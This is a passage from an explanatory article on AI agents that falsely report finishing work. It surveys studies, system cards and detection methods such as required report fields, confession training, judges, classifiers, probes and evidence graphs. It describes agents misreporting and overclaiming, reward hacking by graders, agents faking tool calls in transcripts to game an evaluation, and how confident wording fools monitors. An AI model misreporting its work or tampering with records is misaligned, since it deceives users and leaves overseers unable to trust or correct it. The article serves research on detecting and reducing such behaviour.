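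*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 users' descriptions of agents failing them. In 679 of these (10.3%), the agent misreported its own actions. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting that it had updated all 15.

Mittal and colleagues warn against reading these shares as estimates of how common each failure is. People are more likely to post about unusual or infuriating experiences, and users who don't notice a false report can't post about it. In a survey of 73 experienced users, the failures they rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. Complaints may therefore undercount the most severe misreports.

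### What developers say about their own models

When developers release a model, they usually publish a *system card*, which describes how they tested it and what problems they found. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic. Both companies acknowledge the problem, but their findings are hard to compare because scores depend on the tests a company chooses, while findings from real traffic depend on what its monitoring can detect.

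Anthropic also acknowledges that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The main agent's report is then only as reliable as the subagent's, much as when the air-defence officer on the Vincennes passed on a colleague's report of a descent without looking at his own display. In OverclaimBench, when Opus 5 had to use subagents, it left only 6 of 100 reviews incomplete, but it reported 5 of those 6 misleadingly.

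### Why training might produce false reports

Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations. One is *specification gaming*, in which a model learns to do whatever earns reward, even if its trainers wanted something else. Suppose a grader compares a share *q* of reports with the log. A claim of complete work earns 1 point, or 0 if the grader finds that it is false, and an honest admission of a gap earns *a* points. For an agent that has skipped part of the work, an overclaim earns 1 − *q* on average, so it pays better than honesty whenever

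1 − *q* > *a*

If an admission earns 0.4 points, for example, the grader would have to check more than 60% of reports for honesty to score higher on average than overclaiming. If the grader sees only the final report, *q* is zero, so an overclaim scores higher than any admission that earns less than full marks.

The most direct evidence for this explanation comes from OpenAI, which blamed false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Smyth and colleagues also cite experiments in which training on human ratings made models better at convincing the raters without making them correspondingly more accurate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that cheating was concentrated in its hardest tasks, which fits the explanation because false claims save the most effort on those tasks.

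A log can expose an agent's exaggerated claims only if the agent can't alter it, and some agents have tampered with the evidence. In 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game an evaluation. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts, and METR found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

The other explanation is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a model learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. If the training tasks were so short that the model always did the work it reported, the goal of doing the work and the goal of reporting it as done would have earned the same rewards. The two goals would lead to different behaviour only when the work became long and tedious, as with 240 proofs.

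Nobody has directly tested whether goal misgeneralisation causes overclaiming. It would explain why simpler file collections don't reliably produce overclaims, but so would specification gaming, because skipping work saves little on a short job. The training records could help decide between the two explanations. They should contain overclaims that earned a reward if specification gaming is responsible, but goal misgeneralisation could occur without any.

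Guo and colleagues give another cause, which does not depend on how graders score reports. A tool failure usually reaches the model as a short line of text among many others, and the model may treat it as a minor obstacle and guess the missing result. Their failure-reporting tool had a large effect when the file reader was broken, which supports this explanation. The effect was much smaller when downloads were missing, which suggests that this is only part of the cause.

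OpenAI tried to correct o3's behaviour by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. GPT-5, which was trained against deception, reported every nonexistent file in Guo and colleagues' test but failed to report a broken file reader in 62.5% of cases. In OverclaimBench, 93.6% of the incomplete reviews by the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading. These rates might have been worse without the training, so it may still have had an effect. But the results suggest that a model can learn to admit that some tasks are impossible without learning to admit that it left a possible one unfinished.

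## Whether AI agents can be made to check their reports

An agent that has read nine of 12 fuel gauges can correct its report by writing that it checked nine tanks or by reading the other three gauges. A method that gets agents to report only what they have evidence for may not get them to gather more evidence, or vice versa. If a gauge is stuck at 18.4 metres, an agent that writes "the gauge reads 18.4 metres" claims no more than it knows, but the tank can still overflow. An agent that also reads the flow meters could discover the fault and then leave it out of its report.

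Most methods researchers have tested aim to make agents state only what the evidence they already have supports. This is easier to measure because it only requires comparing a report with the record of the run. Fetching new evidence takes time and at least one more tool call, and it works only if the original error has not spread to the new source.

### A report with required fields

The layout of a report is probably the easiest thing to change. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 invented tasks in which a tool had already failed. For example, a web page had timed out or a test program had crashed. The model received the user's request and the failed tool call's result, and had to reply without trying the tool again. Each model answered every task twice under each of three sets of instructions, and people graded all 3,600 replies.

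The default instructions asked for an accurate and helpful answer. A second version also prohibited claims the evidence did not support and asked the model to disclose what had gone wrong. The third required four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action.

| Share of replies with | Default | Instruction to be transparent | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false claim of success | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
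| Invented details | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Useful help | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

Instructing models to be transparent worked well for some and poorly for others. It cut false success from 34% to 3% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 26.5% to 20.5% for Nemotron Super 3. With the required fields, no model exceeded 2%. A field for limitations gives the model an obvious place to mention the failure, as did the third verdict in Bronder's adventure game. But the version with fields also changed the wording and the rules, so it is unclear from the experiment which change mattered.

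The models mostly made errors when the user pushed for them. Among the first three models tested, the default rate of false success was 85% when the request forced a choice of answer. False success was also common when the user wanted the failure concealed, but close to zero when the request was neutral or urgent, or hinted at an expected answer. The average of 22.8% therefore depends on how many of the test's requests pushed for a false report, and is a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would receive one.

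A more serious limit is that every task contained a visible failure. A program that always wrote "the tool failed" and added general advice would never have falsely claimed success. Tests also need cases in which nothing is wrong, to catch false alarms like those of the models that wrongly accused honest reporters. Suppose tools fail in 100 of 1,000 tasks. At the rates in the table, the required fields would prevent 22 false claims of success. But if they also made the agent doubt 2.5% of the 900 tasks that went well, they would add about as many needless warnings. Zhu and colleagues agree that the benchmark needs matching tasks with working tools. Another limit is that the graders could often tell from the layout which replies had used the fields.

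However, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram reported in *The Agent Knew* (October 2026) that the same format raised the rate of false assurances of compliance in one model, gpt-oss, from 16% to 42%.

Required fields can only hold evidence the agent already has. If a valve jams after the tool has returned "accepted", the agent can fill in all four fields honestly without discovering the jam. The evidence field would at least show that the system had accepted the command, so a careful operator might notice that nobody had confirmed the valve's position.

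### Rewarding honest admissions

Developers can also try to make honesty pay during training. As mentioned earlier, OpenAI responded to o3's false claims by rewarding admissions of failure on impossible tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes three kinds of task, all partly or wholly impossible, that the company gave the reasoning version of GPT-5:

- coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not remove, such as missing network access
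- questions that required a tool which OpenAI had disabled or set to return errors
- requests that lacked something essential, such as the image that a question was about

OpenAI then measured how often each model's answer misrepresented its reasoning or its actions:

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

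These are large improvements, but the tests closely resemble the training tasks. A fourth test, AbstentionBench, came from outside OpenAI and measures whether a model declines to answer questions that have no proper answer. GPT-5 recognised 53% of these questions and o3 44%, a much smaller gain. The habit of admitting failure may transfer only partly to unfamiliar tasks. The two models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward.

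GPT-5's 11% false-report rate with broken browsing tools is hard to compare with the 62.5% that Guo and colleagues found for a broken file reader, because their tasks often required an answer in a fixed format and the two tests defined a false report differently. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, a stricter definition of deception lowered the rate in one impossible coding task from 57% to 2.1%. It makes more sense to compare models within one test than rates from different tests.

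OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes another approach, in which the company trained a version of GPT-5 to produce a second report after its main answer. In this "confession", the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate grader rewards the confession only for honesty. The confession does not affect the reward for the main answer, so the model is not penalized for admitting a fault.

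In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence without checking the count. In its confession, the model admitted that it had not followed the instruction.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That would be about 9% of its violations if it broke instructions in half of all cases, or 44% if it did so in one case in ten. Because the tests were meant to provoke violations, the true share is probably closer to 9%.

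OpenAI also trained a model with a grader that was easy to fool. The model's main answers increasingly fooled the grader, but its confessions became more accurate, even though the same kind of grader scored them. OpenAI suggests that a truthful account is usually easier to produce than a consistent invented one. If that is right, it could matter for agents, because their runs often leave a long record that an invented account would have to match. But the experiments were small, and inventing a consistent account might be easier for a more capable model.

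Almost all the missed confessions occurred when the model was confused or had not realised that it had made a mistake. For example, an agent that believes a jammed valve has closed would not confess that the valve is still open. Confessions can therefore reveal what the agent knows but leaves out, but they do not make it look for new information. They also do not change the main answer, so somebody has to request the confession and read it.

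### What later models show about the training

Later OpenAI models still overclaim. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the model's three versions as a flagship (Sol), a cheaper model (Terra) and the fastest and most economical one (Luna). In Smyth and colleagues' file-review tests, Sol falsely claimed full coverage in 57.6% of its incomplete reviews, Luna in 56.4% and Terra in 34.1%. Terra did not mention that the review was incomplete in another 56.1%, so its lower rate of false claims does not mean that it was much more honest.

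These rates do not show that rewarding admissions had no effect, because the file reviews were tasks that could be completed and nobody knows how high the rates would have been without the training. To find out, someone would have to train two copies of a model, reward only one for admissions, and give both the same long reviews.

Developers could extend the reward to possible tasks by using the log of tool calls. Software can use the log to list the files an agent has not opened, so the grader could compare every report with that list and give no reward for a false claim of full coverage. In the earlier formula, this raises *q*, the share of reports the grader checks, to 1. But this check might also teach agents to open every file and read only one line of each. Some agents in the file reviews already opened every file but read less than half of the lines. Counting the lines read would make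 the check harder to game, but a line can enter an agent's context without affecting its conclusions.

### Judges and simpler detectors

Something other than the agent can also check the run. Companies often use a *judge*, a second language model that reads the record and decides whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five judges on the customer-service runs described earlier and compared them with much simpler classifiers.

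The comparison uses a measure called *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one. Suppose two false successes score 0.8 and 0.4, and three true successes score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a false success with a true one, and the false success scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector gives 1.

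| Runs | Best judge | Simple classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| AppWorld | 0.54 | 0.95 |

The AppWorld figures measure something slightly different, namely how well each method separates false successes from failures that the agent recorded as such.

For customer service, the classifier counts words and pairs of neighbouring words in the agent's last message, and learns from labelled runs which of them tend to accompany false success. For AppWorld, it counts the types of tool call instead. The strongest sign of false success there was a series of calls that only read data, followed by a claim of completion. For example, an agent that reports a purchase after viewing the shopping basket several times, but never placing an order, has probably not bought anything.

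The judges could read the same messages and calls, but they mistook confident language for evidence of success. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated runs with confident closing messages 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure, whatever had happened. In AppWorld, which has no closing messages, they took a long series of calls as a sign that the work was done.

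Better instructions hardly helped. Advani removed the closing message, gave the judges a checklist, asked them to go through the run step by step, and in one version supplied the full task specification. No combination scored above 0.65. In AppWorld, the score of a judge based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 0.37 to 0.27 as the judge received more information. At any score below 0.5, reversing the judge's verdicts would have given better results. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better.

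Advani also compared what share of false successes each method would find if staff could review only the most suspicious tenth of runs. The classifier found 72% and the best judge 13%. These figures are not directly comparable, because the published rates imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's runs and about 45% of the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flags a tenth of runs can find only about 22% of the false successes.

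The judge still does badly after the adjustment. If 7% of runs were false successes, the judge would flag about 8% of runs at the same threshold and still find 13% of the false successes, but only one flag in nine would be correct, compared with one in two for the classifier. In 1,000 runs with 70 false successes, staff who reviewed the classifier's 100 most suspicious runs would find about 50 and miss about 20 among the other 900.

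A classifier of this kind does not transfer well between businesses, because it relies on the vocabulary of the business it was trained on. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on shop runs, or the other way round, its AUROC was at most 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new business raised this to between 0.79 and 0.83. Producing those labels requires checking the true outcome of the runs.

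A confident tone can also mislead the classifier. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident tone, both the classifier and the judges changed their verdicts in about 20% to 25% of cases. A developer who trained agents until the classifier stopped flagging them might get agents that still make false claims but phrase them differently. Neither method checks the database, so they can help staff decide where to look, but staff have to find the new evidence themselves.

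### A second party who can see the result

In the telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system, only 3% of failures (15 cases) were false successes, compared with almost half in the airline and shop tasks. One explanation is that the customer can tell the agent about a remaining fault, such as a phone that still has no signal, before the agent closes the case. The agent can then fix the fault, so that the run no longer counts as a failure, or admit that it cannot.

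If so, this would be the simplest way to get new evidence into a report, because the agent wouldn't have to decide to look. It would also resemble position feedback on a valve.

A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 15 cases. But the telecoms tasks differed from the others in more than one way. The agents had different tools and different problems to solve, and they may have had clearer occasions to hand a case to a human, so the cause is still unknown, as Advani acknowledges. A direct test would be to run the airline tasks twice, once with customers who can see their own bookings and once with customers who cannot, keeping everything else the same.

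A real customer may be a weaker check than a simulated one. People can see whether their phone works, but they may not notice until they reach the airport that their flight was never changed.

### Tracing each claim to its evidence

When nobody can see the result directly, a reviewer has to reconstruct it from the log, which can run to thousands of lines. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes software that organises the log around the agent's claims. It runs alongside the agent, copies every message, tool call and result, and uses them to build a graph linking actions, files, checks and claims. Links can record that a command produced a file, that a test checked a change, or that a result supports a claim.

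A reviewer can start from a sentence in the final report and follow its links back to the evidence. If an agent claims to have checked 12 tanks, the claim should link to 12 gauge readings. If it links to only nine, the reviewer can find the gap without reading the rest of the log. A result with no linked check also shows the reviewer where new evidence would be most useful.

The graph's three layers are not equally reliable. The lowest holds records that fixed rules copy from the session, so it is as reliable as the logging. A language model builds the other two by grouping the records into units of work and those units into phases. It also adds the links, and Kim and colleagues describe everything built on the records as an interpretation. The model could link a claim to a file that does not support it. The claim would then look better documented than it would without the graph, much as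 the Vincennes crew's false report of a descent seemed more credible because it had passed through two people. The interface therefore lets reviewers open the original records and see how the model built the graph.

Kim and colleagues demonstrate the software on one data-analysis session and one coding session. Two demonstrations can show that the links can be built, but not whether reviewers catch more false claims with the graph than with a plain log. A good way to measure that would be to plant overstated claims and compare how many reviewers catch with each.

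*Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (2026) applies a similar idea to writing. An adjudicator reads each claim with its evidence, labels how they are related, and flags what the author should review. This could expose a claim that goes beyond its source, but not one that accurately repeats a source that is wrong.

### Signals inside the model

A model's internal numbers may reveal that a report is unreliable before anyone reads it. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, trained a *probe*, a simple formula that takes these numbers and estimates the risk that the agent will claim a success it has not achieved:

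risk = σ(*w* · *z* + *b*)

Here *z* is a list of the model's internal numbers from the first step and the current step, plus an average of those from the few steps before the current one. The weights *w* and the constant *b* come from labelled runs, and σ converts the result into a value between 0 and 1. If the risk exceeds 0.5, the software interrupts the agent and prompts it to compare its progress with the evidence it has obtained. It does the same before the agent submits its final report.

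The researchers tested this correction on two small models, using tasks that mostly involved broken tools or missing files. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent falsely reported success:

| Model and instructions | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B, pressure to finish | 57.9% | 18.4% |
| Gemma3-12B, neutral | 57.9% | 19.3% |
| Gemma3-12B, asked to be honest | 37.7% | 14.0% |
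| Qwen3-8B, pressure to finish | 80.9% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, neutral | 73.6% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, asked to be honest | 33.1% | 9.8% |

As in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, asking for honesty reduced false reports but left many. The correction reduced them further in every row. For Gemma3-12B, removing the audits made during the run raised the rate from 17.2% to 30.7%, even though the final report was still audited. Intervening early may keep a false belief out of later steps, where it would start to look like established fact.

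The probe reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, compared with 0.72 to 0.84 for judges on the same runs. Those judges did much better than Advani's, and the tasks probably account for much of the difference. A broken tool leaves an error message in the log that a judge can find, while a customer-service run can fail without one.

Xu and colleagues did not measure the opposite mistake, in which an agent completes a task but denies it, so the table shows only the benefits. Repeated audits could well cause this mistake, and required fields might too. The probe also needs access to the model's internal numbers, which the developer has but a company that rents the model over the internet usually doesn't.

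The audit mainly makes the agent reread evidence it already has. It might prompt the agent to try another source when it resumes work, but the probe can only use information that has reached the model. If a tool returns "accepted" and the valve then jams, the agent's internal state will probably look the same as if the valve had closed.

### Four ways to check a refund

Suppose a customer returns a coat, and a shop's agent reports, "I have refunded $80 to your card." Someone who wants to check this could reread the agent's summary, open the log of its tool calls, query the shop's database again or look at the customer's bank record. If the agent's report is false, these sources would catch the following errors:

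| What went wrong | Agent's summary | Tool log | New database query | Bank record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never requested the refund | Misses | Catches | Catches | Catches |
| The tool returned "accepted", but the shop's system lost the request | Misses | Misses | Catches | Catches |
| The shop recorded the refund, but the card company rejected it | Misses | Misses | Misses | Catches |
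| The coat did not qualify for a refund | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |

The summary adds nothing to the original claim. Asking the agent whether it is sure may lead it to admit that it never sent the request, if its context shows this. Confessions and required fields address the same case. Asking cannot reveal what happened after the last tool result.

The log shows what the agent requested and what the tool returned. That would be enough for Smyth and colleagues' test, *LEDGER* or a judge. But here, as with the valve, "accepted" shows only that a command was given, not that it was carried out.

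A new database query can show whether the shop recorded the refund, provided that it checks the right entry. Some systems might mark an order as refunded as soon as the request arrives, so there the query should check for the payment itself. Suppose also that the agent refunded order 1041 when the coat was on order 1014. A query that uses the order number from the agent's report will find the refund on 1041 and miss the mistake. The supervisor who relied on an operator to tell him which valve to inspect had the same problem. A query that starts from the customer's account would show that the coat's order has no refund.

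The bank record comes closest to what the customer cares about, but it arrives late. If the money takes three days, a check on the first day will raise a false alarm for every successful refund. Another $80 from the same shop can also be mistaken for this refund. The shop normally cannot see a customer's account, so it would have to ask the customer or use the payment company's records, which may not show whether the money arrived.

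An agent can be truthful at every stage by reporting only the stage it has evidence for. After the tool result it can write "I have requested the refund", after the query "the shop has recorded it", and after confirmation from the bank "the money has arrived". A good report format would help it choose the right sentence, but it would still need the query result or the bank's confirmation before reporting a later stage.

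The shop could have ordinary software look up every refund after a short delay and attach the result to the report, whether or not the agent thought a check was necessary. Staff would then need to examine only the refunds where the lookup and the agent's report disagree. For the bank stage, the software could compare each day's refunds with the payment company's list a few days later. Someone would still have to decide whether the coat qualified for a refund, based on the purchase date, the coat's condition and the shop's rules.
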